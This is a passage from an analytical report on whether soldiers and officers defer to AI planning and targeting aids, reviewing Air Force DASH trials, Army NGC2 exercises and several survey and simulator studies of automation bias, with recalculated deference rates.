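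Even with these discounts, the result is a serious argument for the software. If an operator had accepted every plan from the best tool without reading it, the share of workable plans would have been twice what the crews achieved alone. Accepting every plan would have beaten human planning on these problems as long as more than 48% of the tool's plans were workable. The argument depends on two assumptions that DASH 3 did not test: that the tool would work about as well in war as it did on carefully prepared data, and that its rare failures would be no more harmful than people's frequent ones.

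The unfamiliar scenario gave the software an advantage over the people competing with it, but it would also have been a hard test of whether people could check the software's plans. Operators who write a workable plan only half the time will presumably struggle to recognize a flawed one. Ohlund also wanted them stressed and short of time. DASH 3 therefore had some of the conditions under which operators are likely to defer to software.

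### What the DASH figures leave out

The final runs of DASH 2 compared crews working alone with crews using the software. But the figures the Air Force released for both trials describe either the crews alone or the software's output.

| Trial and measure | Operators alone | Software's output | Operators using the software |
|---|---|---|---|
| DASH 2, time | 16 minutes for 3 plans | 8 seconds for 10 plans | No public figure |
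| DASH 2, valid plans | No public figure | About 70% for one tool | No public figure |
| DASH 3, time | About 19 minutes | Under one minute | No public figure |
| DASH 3, valid plans | 48% | 97% for the best tool | No public figure |

The machine times exclude the time a person needs to check the plans. At DASH 2's rates, an operator who spent one minute checking each of the ten plans would need just over ten minutes, compared with 16 minutes for three plans without the software. The operator would have more plans to choose from and would save about a third of the time. The near-total saving in the raw figures would be possible only if the operator didn't check the plans.

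The missing data may well exist. The 711th Human Performance Wing, an Air Force research unit, recorded operators' performance, workload and teamwork during DASH 2, but the only published finding is that AI can speed up decisions "while keeping humans at the center of the process". Henley's account of a later trial, the U.S. Air Force article *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration*, is no more specific. The wing's staff were analyzing workload data there on 22 July 2026, according to a photo caption in the article. Dr. Elizabeth Frost, who leads the research laboratory's work on DASH, said the event had shown that a well-designed team of people and machines can free up an operator's mental resources, but she gave no numbers. Lower workload is also ambiguous evidence, because an operator who stops checking the software's plans will have less to do.

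At the same event, laboratory software measured each run in real time and showed the results to developers and operators. It could presumably also log which plans the operators accepted. Matching that log with the evaluators' scores would give a deference rate with little extra work.

The DASH simulations could not fully represent weather, so staff announced its effects themselves, for example by declaring an airfield closed. The operators may then have known something that the software did not. The organizers could also have counted how often operators kept a plan that used a closed airfield.

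The organizers of DASH 3 watched the software's output for hallucinations, the wrong or irrelevant answers that language models sometimes produce, and reported none. This is a good result for the software, but it also means that the operators had no hallucinations to catch.

Henley reports that operators' trust rose during DASH 3. Lt. Ashley Nguyen, who had been skeptical, said that some of the plans were "about 80% solutions" and a good foundation, and that this had increased the lieutenant's trust. The remark is encouraging because Nguyen noticed that the plans were imperfect. It also suggests that operators were finishing the plans instead of just accepting or rejecting them. For operators who work this way, a deference rate would have to be based on how many of a plan's original flaws remain after editing.

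Operators may not always have such a large role. In SIGNAL Media's *Navigating ‘Human-in-the-Loop’ and ‘Human-on-the-Loop’*, Ohlund describes a person "on the loop" as someone who makes some final decisions after the computer has sorted, ranked and sequenced the options. The outcome then depends almost entirely on whether the person can spot a bad recommendation. Ohlund also wants future trials to pose ambiguous problems with no perfect answer. These would be more like war, but evaluators would find it harder to tell which recommendations were wrong.

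### The Army's Ivy Sting events

The US Army's Next Generation Command and Control (NGC2) is a much larger project than any DASH tool. It combines radios, computers, shared data and applications in one network for a whole division. Some of the applications use AI to recognize targets, plan missions or predict supply needs. The Army requested about $3.3 billion for NGC2 in fiscal year 2026, according to *Army Modernization* (2026), a report by GAO, the audit agency of Congress. The 4th Infantry Division in Colorado tested a version from a team led by Anduril, which makes drones and military software, and the 25th Infantry Division in Hawaii tested software from a team led by Lockheed Martin.

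The 4th Infantry Division built up to a full-scale exercise through a series of events called Ivy Sting. GAO lists them as monthly from August 2025 to March 2026, but the division's commander, Maj. Gen. Patrick Ellis, described a major event every other month. *Ivy Mass exercises NGC2 at division scale* (Bailey and Walker, 2026) counts five. In Ivy Sting 1, an observer on a hill sent target information through the network to a single gun. Ivy Sting 2, in November 2025, included three guns, a drone and an AI model that recognized tanks.

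Ellis said in Breaking Defense's *'That's a tank'* (2025) that the division had spent the previous week training that model on the old vehicles that serve as targets on the same range. The model was good at identifying one kind of target, and the next challenge was to add more. When the model identified a tank with high confidence, a soldier looked at the result before the attack went ahead. In the U.S. Army's *Next Generation Command and Control* (2025), the transcript of a press call, Ellis said that the command posts stood next to each other and that no other unit competed for the space: "We own the training area. We own the airspace."

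These conditions are sensible for connecting new equipment for the first time. But the soldier was approving an identification that the model had just been trained to make correctly. The published accounts don't show what the soldier would have done if the model had labeled a civilian truck as a tank with high confidence.

The early events also took place before the prototype's security was complete. An internal Army memo rated the prototype "very high risk" because of fundamental security problems, BNN Bloomberg (2025) reported. Anduril and the Army replied that they had already fixed the problems. Anduril's founder, Palmer Luckey, said in Washington Technology's *Army to test next-gen C2 prototype for the second time* (2025) that the company had since turned on features that were not part of the initial prototype. If so, the memo was out of date, but the initial prototype had run without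 protections it would need in war.

The Army's independent evaluators reported on an event in January and February 2026, evidently Ivy Sting 4, which the U.S. Army's own *4th Infantry Division showcases Ivy Sting 4* (2026) calls a "significant demonstration". They judged the data links resilient and effective, "while not stressed to the fullest capacity". They left it to later events to examine how shared data and cloud computing would work when an enemy blocks or degrades the network. This matters for deference because a planning tool that has lost its connection may keep recommending plans based on old data, and a staff whose network always works never has to detect this problem.

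Some of the harder trials followed within months. In one, simulated jamming cut a cavalry squadron off from the division's cloud. Its commander said in Defence Industry Europe's *U.S. Army 4th Infantry Division tests next-generation command systems* that the squadron could still track the battle and carry out its tasks. Then, in April and May 2026, the division held Ivy Mass, a large exercise with a live opposing force and a team that made cyber and electronic attacks. *Emulating the invisible threat* (Feeney, 2026) describes how engineers fitted vehicles with a device that imitates jamming without transmitting anything. When a link failed, soldiers had to work out whether the cause was a broken cable, faulty equipment or an enemy attack. Their reports about overcoming interference rose from two or three in a typical exercise to hundreds.

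Ivy Mass was a tougher test than the Ivy Stings. The goals Bailey and Walker list for it include faster decisions, less mental effort for soldiers and systems that stay available under attack, but not catching the AI's mistakes.

### Project Convergence Capstone 6

The series led up to Project Convergence Capstone 6, held from 20 to 29 July 2026 at the National Training Center in California. According to Hürriyet Daily News' *10,000 troops test drones, AI in Mojave exercise*, nearly 10,000 troops from the United States and four allied countries tested more than 90 technologies. The troops faced the center's resident opposing force. A simulation team added neighboring units and more enemy forces, largely to load the network with a realistic volume of messages. More than 100 assessors recorded the results. In *Simulated threat environment pushes the Army's NGC2 network to its limits*, Borgeson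 (2026) quotes the team's leader as hoping that a fuller model of jamming and similar attacks would be ready "by the next experiment".

A reporter spent four days there for DefenseScoop's *‘Ready, but not done’* (2026) and spoke with dozens of soldiers. The soldiers liked the real-time tracking of units and some AI applications. But equipment overheated, and soldiers found that a T-shirt soaked in iced water could keep some antennas working. Connections also dropped fairly often, and some applications did not show all the data soldiers needed.

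The missing data is the failure most relevant to whether soldiers defer to AI, because a soldier with an incomplete picture has less information to check a recommendation against. Soldiers could see or feel the other failures. They would get no such sign of a wrong recommendation from an application that was otherwise working. The public accounts of Capstone 6 do not cover how often the AI applications were wrong or what soldiers did when they were.

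On the last day, the Army announced that NGC2 was ready to scale across the force, according to the U.S. Army's *Army leaders* (2026). Ellis was more guarded, calling it "functional but not optimized".

### Whether attention turns experiments into showcases

In *Project Convergence*, Thomas Spoehr (2020), who directed defense research at the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, praised the first Project Convergence experiment, held in Arizona in 2020, as quick, fairly cheap and informative. But he feared that as the event attracted more money, participants and publicity, failure would become more embarrassing, until organizers settled the results in advance and staged a demonstration to win funding. He quoted Harold Gehman, a former head of Joint Forces Command, the headquarters that ran Millennium Challenge, on the constant pressure to turn experiments into something more familiar,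 such as tests or training. Spoehr recommended admitting only the participants and systems that help answer questions chosen beforehand.

Capstone 6 included more than 90 technologies, so assessors would find it hard to tell which of them had improved or harmed a decision. The Army invited reporters to watch what Axios' *How the Army is securing its AI battlefield future* (2026) calls "staged combat". A month before the event, the military's media service, DVIDS, described it as a validation that would let the Army move quickly from prototypes to wider delivery. Like the plan for Millennium Challenge, that description left no room for failure.

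The Army's defenders can point out that it does report failures. In 2020 it flew reporters to Arizona for the final day, and two weapons missed or failed in front of them. C4ISRNET reported that a drone lost its network connection while guiding a munition to its target, and that an artillery shell landed accurately but did not explode. Gen. Mike Murray, who led the command responsible, confirmed the lost connection and said, "It's OK to fail." Spoehr credited the Army for this attitude. In 2026 Gen. Christopher LaNeve said that the Army would abandon systems that did not perform as advertised, although officials did not name any.

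This is a good answer to the charge that the Army rigs its results, and Capstone 6 was far less protective of its participants than Millennium Challenge. But this answer does not help much with the question of deference to AI, because the failures the Army reports are mostly equipment failures. The 2020 event also included FIRESTORM, an AI system that recommended which weapon should attack each target. Its recommendations often appeared almost instantly, and operators could review and approve them quickly. Observers could see operators approve the recommendations, but the published account does not mention whether any were wrong.

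Another defense is that early trials are meant to be easy so that promising ideas survive. A harsh test in the second week of programming would eliminate good tools along with bad ones. Claude made this case for DASH 2, saying that two weeks did not leave enough time for all the checks and that a tool for real use would take longer. Lt. Col. Timothy Light, who commanded an attack helicopter battalion at Ivy Mass, argued that soldiers should get a "less than perfect solution" early because their feedback helps developers fix it fast. According to the U.S. Army's *Project Convergence-Capstone 6*, the Army's futures command runs more than 200 smaller experiments a year that feed into Project Convergence, so a weak idea has many chances to fail before it gets there.

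The defense is sound as long as a harder test comes before anyone relies on the tool. It works well for DASH, because the Air Force mainly uses the trials to decide what to ask companies for later, and Ohlund said that none of the DASH 3 tools was ready for operational use. It is weaker for NGC2. Capstone 6 was supposed to be the harder test, but in June 2026, a month before it took place, the Army chose Anduril to lead the shared data layer under a ten-year contract worth up to $20 billion. The Army can still drop individual applications, and the data layer itself makes no recommendations. But the AI applications will reach new units through that layer, and Lawrence (2026) reported in *III Armored Corps receiving baseline NGC2 capabilities* that the corps, in Texas, was already receiving the baseline system by 21 September.

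## Survey experiments with volunteer cadets and soldiers

The Air Force and Army trials produced no public count of how often people accepted wrong advice. Survey experiments can produce one because the researchers write the advice and know which of it is wrong. They randomly vary what each participant sees in a questionnaire, which gives the method good internal validity. The method is also cheap enough to reach hundreds or thousands of people. Its external validity is weaker because participants make quick decisions about hypothetical events.

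Three survey experiments with military participants appeared in 2026, and all three describe soldiers and officers as warier of AI than many critics assume. The one that comes closest to measuring how often people defer to AI took place at West Point, the US Army's officer academy.

### Ten aircraft in twelve minutes

In May 2025, the director of West Point's required introductory course in international relations emailed 529 cadets and asked for volunteers. Kahn and colleagues received 236 completed surveys, a response rate of 44.6%. Cadets who finished earned bonus points worth 0.1% of the course total. The median completion time was 12 minutes.

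The cadets decided whether each aircraft in a series of pictures belonged to their own military or to an enemy. They compared the taper of the wings, the shape of the wing tips and the shape of the tail with a guide. They first did five practice rounds with feedback and no time limit. In the ten real rounds, they had 10 or 7 seconds, and the researchers obscured part of the picture. In the first five of these, enough remained visible to work out the answer. The last five were harder, and where the researchers completely hid one of the features, a cadet could not check the answer by eye.

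Each cadet first gave an answer. In eight of the nine conditions, the cadet then received a recommendation from either an AI algorithm or a human analyst and could keep or change the answer. A short description presented the source as either extensively tested or still in testing. The source, the description and whether the recommendation was right varied at random. In the ninth condition, the cadet received no recommendation and could not revise the answer. Committing to a first answer may have made cadets less willing to change it.

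Horowitz and Kahn had run the same experiment in 2022 with 9,000 adults in nine countries, reported in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023). They found that automation bias varied with people's background in AI in a pattern like the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overrate their understanding of it. To get a group similar to the cadets, Kahn and colleagues kept only the 702 participants who had attended university and were 25 or younger.

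### One result and four rates

The cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9% of trials, compared with 9.0% for the young public sample. The paper later gives predicted rates of 8.3% and 18.2% for the same behavior, calculated with a different denominator.

For the first pair, the researchers counted all the easier trials with AI advice, whether the advice was right or wrong. The cadets had 516 such trials and switched from a right answer to a wrong one in 20 of them. But the advice was wrong in only about half of the trials, or about 258, and 20 out of 258 is 7.8%.

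The second pair of figures comes from a statistical model that the researchers fitted only to the trials with wrong advice, so it is the pair to use for how people respond to bad advice. The model adjusts for age, sex, AI background, attitudes to AI and practice scores. It gives 8.3% for the cadets (95% confidence interval 4.4% to 12.1%) and 18.2% for the public (15.0% to 21.3%).

But wrong advice can only mislead someone who starts with the right answer. The cadets got 77% of the practice rounds right. If their first answers in the easier rounds were equally accurate, wrong advice contradicted a right answer about 199 times and matched a mistake the cadet had already made about 59 times. The 20 switches can support very different rates, depending on how one treats those 59 cases.

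| What the rate measures | Calculation | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Switches to wrong advice, as a share of all easier trials with AI advice | 20 of 516 | 3.9% |
| Switches to wrong advice, as a share of trials with wrong advice | 20 of about 258 | About 8% |
| Switches to wrong advice, as a share of trials where it contradicted a right answer | 20 of about 199 | About 10% |
| Final answers that matched wrong advice | About 79 of 258 | About 31% |

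The last row gives the full deference rate, but most of those 79 mistakes would have happened without the AI. The third row best isolates the AI's influence, although it depends on a guess about the first answers.

These rates describe the cadets as a group. The study can't show whether a few cadets habitually defer to AI or most do so occasionally, because each cadet saw wrong AI advice in an easier round only 1.1 times on average, and about 28% probably never did.

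### Cadets who agreed with the AI and counted as averse to it

The paper also reports algorithm aversion in 229 of the cadets' 516 trials (44.4%), but this count seems to include many trials in which cadets agreed with the AI. If all 229 were real cases of aversion, cadets would have been more than ten times as likely to reject good advice as to accept bad advice.

The reported total of 516 trials appears to include those in which the AI and the cadet agreed from the start. Four of the nine conditions involved AI advice, so with 236 cadets and five easier rounds each, about 236 × 5 × 4/9 = 524 trials should have included it, which is close to the reported total. Because the advice was right half the time at random, it would have contradicted the cadet in about half of these trials, however skilled the cadet was. Counting only disagreements would therefore give about 260 trials.

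This matters because the researchers counted cadets as following advice only if they switched to it. A cadet who correctly identified an enemy aircraft, read that the AI agreed and kept the answer would count as having rejected correct advice. This is an inference from the totals, and the paper describes a filter for advice that contradicted the first answer. But if that filter had applied to the whole count, about half of the 516 trials would be missing.

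Suppose again that 77% of first answers were right. Then about 199 of the 229 supposed rejections came from cadets who already had the right answer. That leaves about 30 real rejections in the roughly 59 trials where right advice contradicted a wrong answer. If the cadets improved after practice and got 85% of first answers right, there were only about 10 real rejections in 39 such trials. Either way, real rejections make up about 2% to 6% of all trials, not 44.4%.

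The same problem explains why the public's aversion rate, 45.1%, is almost identical. Only trials with correct advice can count toward the rate, so it cannot go much above 50%, and both groups kept most of their first answers. Kahn and colleagues warn that their measure is rough, since people may keep an answer because they are confident in it rather than because they distrust the AI.

The cadets look better in the recalculated numbers than in the published ones. They switched answers about half the time when their first answer was wrong and the AI was right, and about 10% of the time when their first answer was right and the AI was wrong. These estimates are rough, but the cadets seem to have had some sense of when they needed help, which calibrated reliance requires. The paper's main conclusion, that cadets are fairly well calibrated, may be better supported than its aversion figure suggests.

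### Why the cadets did better than the public

Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and training in AI made the cadets less prone to automation bias, but acknowledge that they cannot prove it. The cadets did know more about AI. About 14% answered both questions on an AI quiz correctly, compared with 0.28% of the 9,000 adults in the earlier study.

But the cadets took the survey three years later than the public sample. In 2022, many participants would have had little contact with AI chatbots, and by 2025 most young people had probably seen one confidently give a wrong answer. The paper argues that the gap matters little, because identifying aircraft requires no knowledge of technology and the average person still knows little about AI. This argument supports comparing the two groups' skill more than comparing their trust, since the paper also attributes part of the cadets'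 greater familiarity with AI to the intervening years.

The cadets were also better at the task. The public sample got only 52% of the practice rounds right, barely better than guessing between two options. Someone who is guessing has good reason to take advice, so switching to the AI's answer may show a sensible lack of confidence rather than excessive trust in machines. The researchers adjusted for practice scores and found they made no significant difference. But low skill could have two effects that cancel out. A less skilled participant has fewer right answers to switch away from, but is probably more willing to change each one.

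General attitudes toward AI do not explain the gap well. On a trust scale from 0 to 1, the cadets averaged 0.61 and the public 0.59, yet the cadets followed wrong advice less than half as often. The answers to individual questions are more informative. Among the public, people who thought AI more accurate than humans outnumbered those who disagreed by about 27 percentage points, while among the cadets, those who disagreed outnumbered those who agreed by 7 points. But the cadets were also more excited about AI and more convinced of its benefits, which kept their combined trust score close to the public's.

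The cadets changed their answers more often when the adviser was described as well tested (8.5% of cases) than when it was described as still in testing (4.6%). Whether the adviser was an AI or a human made almost no difference. The paper's summary statistics give a higher overall switching rate, so the two percentages are less certain than the difference between them. Kahn and colleagues read the cadets' response to the testing description as a sign of good calibration, since a tool's testing record is normally a reason to believe it.

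In this experiment, however, chance decided which advice was right, so the well-tested adviser was right no more often than the untested one. The cadets could not have known that, and their response was reasonable. It also shows that a favorable description can raise reliance even when the advice is no better. An officer who hears that 97% of a planning tool's plans were valid in an Air Force trial has heard such a description.

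### Cadets as stand-ins for commanders

One reason to study cadets, Kahn and colleagues argue, is that the Army draws its leaders overwhelmingly from West Point graduates. All cadets go through basic military training and learn about AI, whatever their main subject, and they know they may one day use it when lives are at stake. Every cadet has to take the course used for recruitment, so the invitation reached more than just technology enthusiasts. Earlier researchers had also used West Point cadets to study military attitudes toward force.

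These are good reasons to prefer cadets to ordinary students, but weaker reasons to treat them as commanders. The average participant was just under 23 and would graduate as a second lieutenant, the Army's most junior officer rank. A division commander has decades more experience, which may make it easier to recognize a bad plan, and a large staff that filters the AI's output. The paper recommends repeating the study with sergeants, with other services and with mid- and late-career officers, who may be more or less prone to automation bias.

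The paper gives several reasons why serving officers might defer more. The pace of battle could push them to delegate decisions to software they know makes mistakes. Officers who are aware of their own limits may expect too much of a machine that is supposed to be more accurate. Superiors may also order officers to follow the software. The fault would then lie with the procedure, and a test of individual judgment would miss it.

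Defense One (2026) presented the study as a test of whether the pressures of battle would make soldiers more likely to trust faulty AI output. Time was the only such pressure on the cadets. In the rounds that produced the main results, they could also check the AI's answer against a picture and a guide, which a staff at war often cannot do. The researchers left the harder rounds out of this analysis because participants could not verify the advice. Those rounds are arguably closer to a commander's position, because a commander can seldom confirm by looking that a course of action will work.

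The design also excluded errors of omission. When the cadets received no recommendation, they moved on to the next aircraft after their first answer, so the researchers could not see whether its absence made them less watchful.

### Israeli soldiers and a replica targeting system

The second study, *Black Box Warfare* (2026), published online in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution* in July, involved people closer to actual targeting. Yahli Shereshevsky, Michael Gross and Ryan Shandler rebuilt the interface and functions of an AI system used to select military targets, then ran two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel. According to the abstract, reproduced in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026), they found "strong evidence of algorithmic aversion", especially when a strike threatened many civilians.

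The University of Haifa's project plan, *The Use of Military AI Tools vs. "Traditional" Decision-Making in Targeting Processes*, describes simulated scenarios in which participants assess the same kind of intelligence about a target from either an AI system or human analysts. According to Shereshevsky's (2026) summary of the results in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than from an AI system, but more detailed information eliminated the difference. The team found no evidence of automation bias.

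This seriously challenges the common assumption that human approval of AI targets is a rubber stamp. Shereshevsky argues that legal and ethical scholars often assume this without having tested it, and that they overlook research in which people hesitate to rely on machines when the stakes are high. The sample is more than eight times the size of West Point's, and a realistic interface brings the task closer to real work than a picture of a wing does.

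But aversion in this sense is a difference between two approval rates, and both rates can be high. Suppose soldiers approve 80% of strikes based on human intelligence and 70% of those based on AI. They are averse to the AI relative to the human analyst, but if all the recommended targets are wrong, they have still accepted 70% of the AI's mistakes. The abstract and Shereshevsky's summary do not give separate approval rates for right and wrong recommendations, so they support a conclusion about which source soldiers prefer, but not about how often soldiers catch errors.

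For the same reason, it is hard to tell whether the lower approval of AI strikes was a mistake. A soldier who declines to bomb a building because an unexplained program marked it and many civilians live there may be showing good judgment. Calling the lower approval "aversion" requires a standard for which strikes deserved approval.

There are also two possible explanations for why the gap disappeared when soldiers were given explanations. According to the abstract, explanations reduced aversion and promoted "more thoughtful evaluations". The soldiers may have used the added detail to separate good targets from bad ones, which would be an improvement. Or the detail may simply have made the AI more persuasive, leading them to approve more of both, as participants in the used-car experiment did with the richer display.

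The strikes were simulated, so nobody died when a participant approved one. But the scenarios varied the expected harm to civilians, and soldiers who had lived through a recent war may have found them easy to take seriously. The two summaries describe the participants only as military personnel and omit how the team recruited them and how many had ever approved a strike. Such experience could matter a great deal, because approving targets may feel different to someone who has done it many times.

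Feelings toward the enemy also seem to affect approval of strikes. In a comment on Schneier on Security, one reader of the article reported that participants who felt more vengeful toward the adversary approved more strikes, as did men and political conservatives. A blog comment is weak evidence, but if anger increases approval regardless of the target's source, a study conducted in a calmer period will underestimate how many bad targets soldiers approve in the weeks after an attack.

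The results do not strictly conflict with reports that Israeli operators in Gaza approved some AI-generated targets in as little as 20 seconds. A soldier can prefer a human analyst's advice and still approve most of what the AI suggests, particularly if no analyst is available.

The harm caused by a given deference rate also depends on the number of recommendations, so officers could be much more skeptical of an AI system than of a human process and still approve many more wrong targets from it. Shereshevsky gives the example of a human process that finds 100 legitimate targets in a year and an AI system that generates 50 a day, which is more than 180 times as many. If one recommendation in twenty is wrong in both cases, and officers approve half of the human process's errors but only a tenth of the AI's, they would approve two or three wrong targets a year from the human process and about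 90 from the AI.

### What senior officers say they would trust

The third study, *AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko, 2026), surveyed people closer to high command. They were officers attending the US Army and Naval War Colleges in October 2023, a group from which the services will choose generals and admirals. Most were between 36 and 55 years old. They evaluated descriptions of AI systems but had no recommendations to accept or reject, so the results are evidence only about their attitudes.

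Lushenko used a conjoint experiment, a method market researchers also use to learn which product features people value. Each officer read about a large war against an enemy of similar strength, in which the US Army adopts a new AI technology. The survey software randomly set nine features of the description, including the system's purpose, its precision, how much control humans kept, how many civilians died, how many American soldiers it saved and who regulated it. Each officer rated nine of these combinations on a scale from strong distrust to strong trust. Because the features varied independently, Lushenko could estimate how much each one affected trust.

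Civilian deaths had the largest effect on trust. On a scale from 0 to 1, the highest death toll reduced trust by 0.31 compared with a toll of at most two. Maximum precision raised trust by 0.11 compared with moderate precision, and international regulation raised it by 0.09 compared with none. Full autonomy lowered trust by 0.09 compared with a system that shared control with people. Trust did not clearly differ by whether the system worked on the ground, in the air or in space, or by whether China or Russia had adopted it too.

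Lushenko takes these results as evidence against the claim that soldiers uncritically defer to machines. The results do show that the officers' trust was conditional. One wrote, "I will never fully trust AI, no matter how good it is." Another wanted accuracy above 95% for strike systems without a human to hold accountable. That is a standard for adopting a tool, and it doesn't show what the officer would do when a tool that meets it is wrong.

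Different summaries can also make the same survey's respondents sound more or less skeptical. *Trust but verify* (Lushenko, 2024), a commentary apparently based on the survey, reported that service members question the merits of teaming with machines. But most of the average ratings in the later article were between about 0.58 and 0.70, on the trusting side of the midpoint. Only the systems with the highest civilian death toll were rated below the midpoint, at 0.47.

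The survey scenario also differs from the planning tools that headquarters now test, because it describes a military technology in use on the battlefield. The article, however, is about strategic decisions, such as whether to escalate a crisis. Lushenko argues that officers probably apply similar standards at every level, and suggests that researchers who disagree write scenarios specifically about strategy. He also acknowledges that the survey could not reproduce the lack of sleep and the anxiety of a real crisis.

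### How much volunteers can distort the result

More than half of the West Point cadets ignored the invitation, so the results may suffer from volunteer bias, which arises when people who take part in a study differ from those who do not in ways that affect the result. Cadets who spend 12 minutes on a survey for 0.1% of a course grade may be unusually conscientious, and conscientious people may check an aircraft's tail more carefully before they believe an algorithm. Volunteers might also be keener on AI than their classmates, and therefore more willing to follow it.

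It is possible to calculate how far this could distort the result in the worst case. Let *V* be the deference rate among the volunteers and *N* the rate that the other cadets would have shown if they had taken the survey. Since 44.6% responded, the rate for everyone invited is:

Overall rate = 0.446·V + 0.554·N

The study's best estimate of *V* is 8.3%. Nothing in the data reveals *N*, which could be anything from 0% to 100%.

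| Rate among cadets who did not respond | Rate among all 529 invited |
|---|---|
| 0% | 3.7% |
| 8.3%, the same as the volunteers | 8.3% |
| 18.2%, the same as the public sample | 13.8% |
| 26.2% | 18.2% |
| 100% | 59.1% |

Without further assumptions, the rate for all the invited cadets is therefore between 3.7% and 59.1%. Allowing for statistical uncertainty in the 8.3% widens the range to between 2.0% and 60.8%.

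The true rate is probably far from both extremes. It would be 59.1% only if every cadet who ignored the email always followed wrong advice, and 3.7% only if none of them ever did. The first is hard to believe of cadets who attend the same academy, take the same course and have had similar training as those who responded. Most people skip a survey for ordinary reasons, such as an approaching exam or a full inbox, that have little to do with how they treat an algorithm. Even in the public sample, whose members were on average much worse at the task, the rate was only 18.2%.

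The fourth row of the table is a more useful test than the extremes. For the cadets as a whole to be as prone to automation bias as the public, those who did not respond would have to defer at about 26%, more than three times the volunteers' rate. That is possible but unlikely, so volunteer bias by itself probably does not account for the whole difference. A moderate bias could still push the cadets' true rate from 8% to 12% or 14%. (The calculation treats the public sample's own rate as exact, although some of the people invited to that survey presumably declined as well.)

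The width of this range depends only on the share of people who did not respond, so a larger sample would not narrow it, and 2,015 participants are not automatically more representative than 236. If a team had to invite 20,000 soldiers to get 2,015 answers, the range would be about 90 percentage points wide. Researchers can narrow it by persuading more people to take part, or by making the test part of a compulsory class where ethics rules allow that. They can also compare early volunteers with people who respond only after several reminders, on the assumption that these late responders resemble those who never answer.

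The calculation covers only the 529 invited cadets on the day of the survey. Even if all of them had responded, applying the result to a brigade commander under fire would require a different argument.

### What changes when people know that they are in a study

Everyone in these experiments knew that researchers would examine their answers. A reader of Schneier on Security wondered whether the Israeli participants had judged the strikes differently because they were being studied. None of the three studies included a comparison group unaware of being studied, so they cannot measure such an effect, but there are reasons to expect one.

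At West Point, the director of a course the cadets were taking invited them to take part. The academy's theme that academic year, "The Human and the Machine", encouraged cadets to think about how leaders should handle AI. Cadets who had learned that a good officer does not obey a computer blindly might have looked more carefully at an aircraft in the survey for that reason. The measured rate of deference to AI would then be lower than in routine use, when nobody seems to be checking.

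The pressure of being observed can also increase deference to AI. Lushenko notes that leaders shape how their subordinates behave, and that some trust in AI may be a performance for others. A captain whose commanding general has just praised a new planning tool in front of reporters may find it easier to accept the tool's plan than to explain what is wrong with it. The demonstrations in Nevada and California involved more of this pressure than a survey does, because developers and senior officers were often nearby.

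Lushenko removed identifying details from the officers' answers, and argues that the conjoint design also makes people less likely to give the answers they think others want. Because nine features change at once, an officer can give a low rating without obviously objecting to AI itself. This helps when measuring attitudes, but less when testing deference, where the socially acceptable response is to get the answer right and most people try harder if they know someone is scoring them.

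Officers in war are also observed. Their superiors see the results every day, and investigators may later ask why they approved a strike. But an investigation comes months afterward, if at all, while the pressure to keep up with the battle is immediate. By contrast, a cadet with one aircraft on the screen and a researcher waiting for the answer has good reason to be careful and nothing else to do.

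## Short simulator sessions and how reliance changes with use

Participants have to do more in a simulator than on a questionnaire. They must act within seconds as a scene unfolds, and the computer records what they do. But a session may last only minutes, while a staff at war would use the same software for months, and the staff's habits of checking its output could change a great deal in that time.

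### Australian trainees at a remote gun

Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues ran an experiment in August and September 2024 with 81 trainee officers at the Australian Defence Force Academy (*Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*). Most were in their third year, and almost half had taken a course in military ethics.

Each trainee played a gunner who controls a weapon from a shelter 500 meters away and protects colleagues on a reconnaissance mission. In each of 12 filmed scenes, which lasted about 20 seconds, the trainee either aimed and clicked a mouse to shoot or let the clip run out. Trainees learned in the briefing that armed civilians lived in the area, so carrying a weapon did not by itself make someone an enemy. They could fire only after positively identifying hostile intent.

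In one set of scenes, a person in military or civilian clothes came out of a cabin with a rifle or a camera. In the other, a man or woman with a gun or a phone walked past a friendly soldier. Some clips had boxes and labels on the picture, like those that object-recognition software produces. The researchers wrote these labels themselves and made some of them wrong.

Whether the labels were right, wrong or absent made no statistically significant difference to how often trainees chose correctly. This held in all four analyses, which covered each set of scenes at higher and lower video resolution. What the person was carrying mattered in three of the four. Dobos and colleagues conclude that the trainees mostly trusted their own eyes, but say it would be "too hasty" to infer that such labels will have no effect in a real battle.

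The experiment could easily have missed a modest effect because its 972 decisions were spread over four analyses and three label conditions. The published estimates allow a rough check, assuming that right, wrong and missing labels were about equally common. If trainees decide correctly half the time when the label is wrong, the most precise of the four analyses gives a 95% confidence interval of about 36% to 70% for their success when the label is right. If wrong labels had really cut correct decisions from 50% to 40%, that analysis would have had only about a one-in-five chance of detecting the drop. An effect of that size is plausible, since the West Point cadets gave up a right answer for wrong AI advice about 10% of the time.

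It is also unclear how easily the trainees could see the right choice on their own. Dobos and colleagues describe it as fairly obvious, and in the gun-or-phone scenes trainees chose correctly about 95% of the time, which left few errors for labels to correct. But in the rifle-or-camera scenes, if the published coefficients come from a standard logistic model, trainees at the higher resolution chose correctly about 93% of the time when the person held a rifle and only about 29% of the time when the person held a camera, apparently shooting the person in the remaining cases.

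A correct label could have helped a lot in those camera scenes, but it does not seem to have helped much. That would be a serious case of algorithm aversion. The evidence is limited, though, because each analysis estimated one label effect for rifle and camera scenes together, which could hide a benefit confined to the camera scenes. Identifying an object also doesn't show what the person holding it intends.

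The trainees had good reasons to ignore the labels. They were told in the briefing that labels could be incorrect, which Dobos and colleagues offer as one explanation for the result. If the three conditions were equally common, half of the labels that appeared were wrong, and such a tool deserves very little weight. The result is therefore weak evidence of how officers would treat a planning tool like the best one in DASH 3, whose plans were valid 97% of the time. A planning tool also recommends an action, whereas these labels only named objects.

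People may defer to advice more on planning problems than they did on these scenes. *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* cites research in which automation bias was especially strong in ambiguous or rare cases, under time pressure, and with interfaces that encouraged people to accept advice by default. The trainees, like the West Point cadets, could at least check the advice against a picture.

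### A good tool may make no mistakes in a short session

The Australian researchers could be sure that their trainees saw wrong labels because they had inserted them. In a session that relies on a tool's natural errors, there may be none to see. If each recommendation is right with probability *a*, and errors occur independently, the chance that *n* recommendations contain no errors is:

Chance of no errors = aⁿ

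With 97% sound advice, a session of 20 recommendations has a 54% chance of containing no error. With 99%, the chance is 82%.

| Share of advice that is right | No errors in 20 | Two or more errors in 20 | No errors in 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 36% | 26% | Under 1% |
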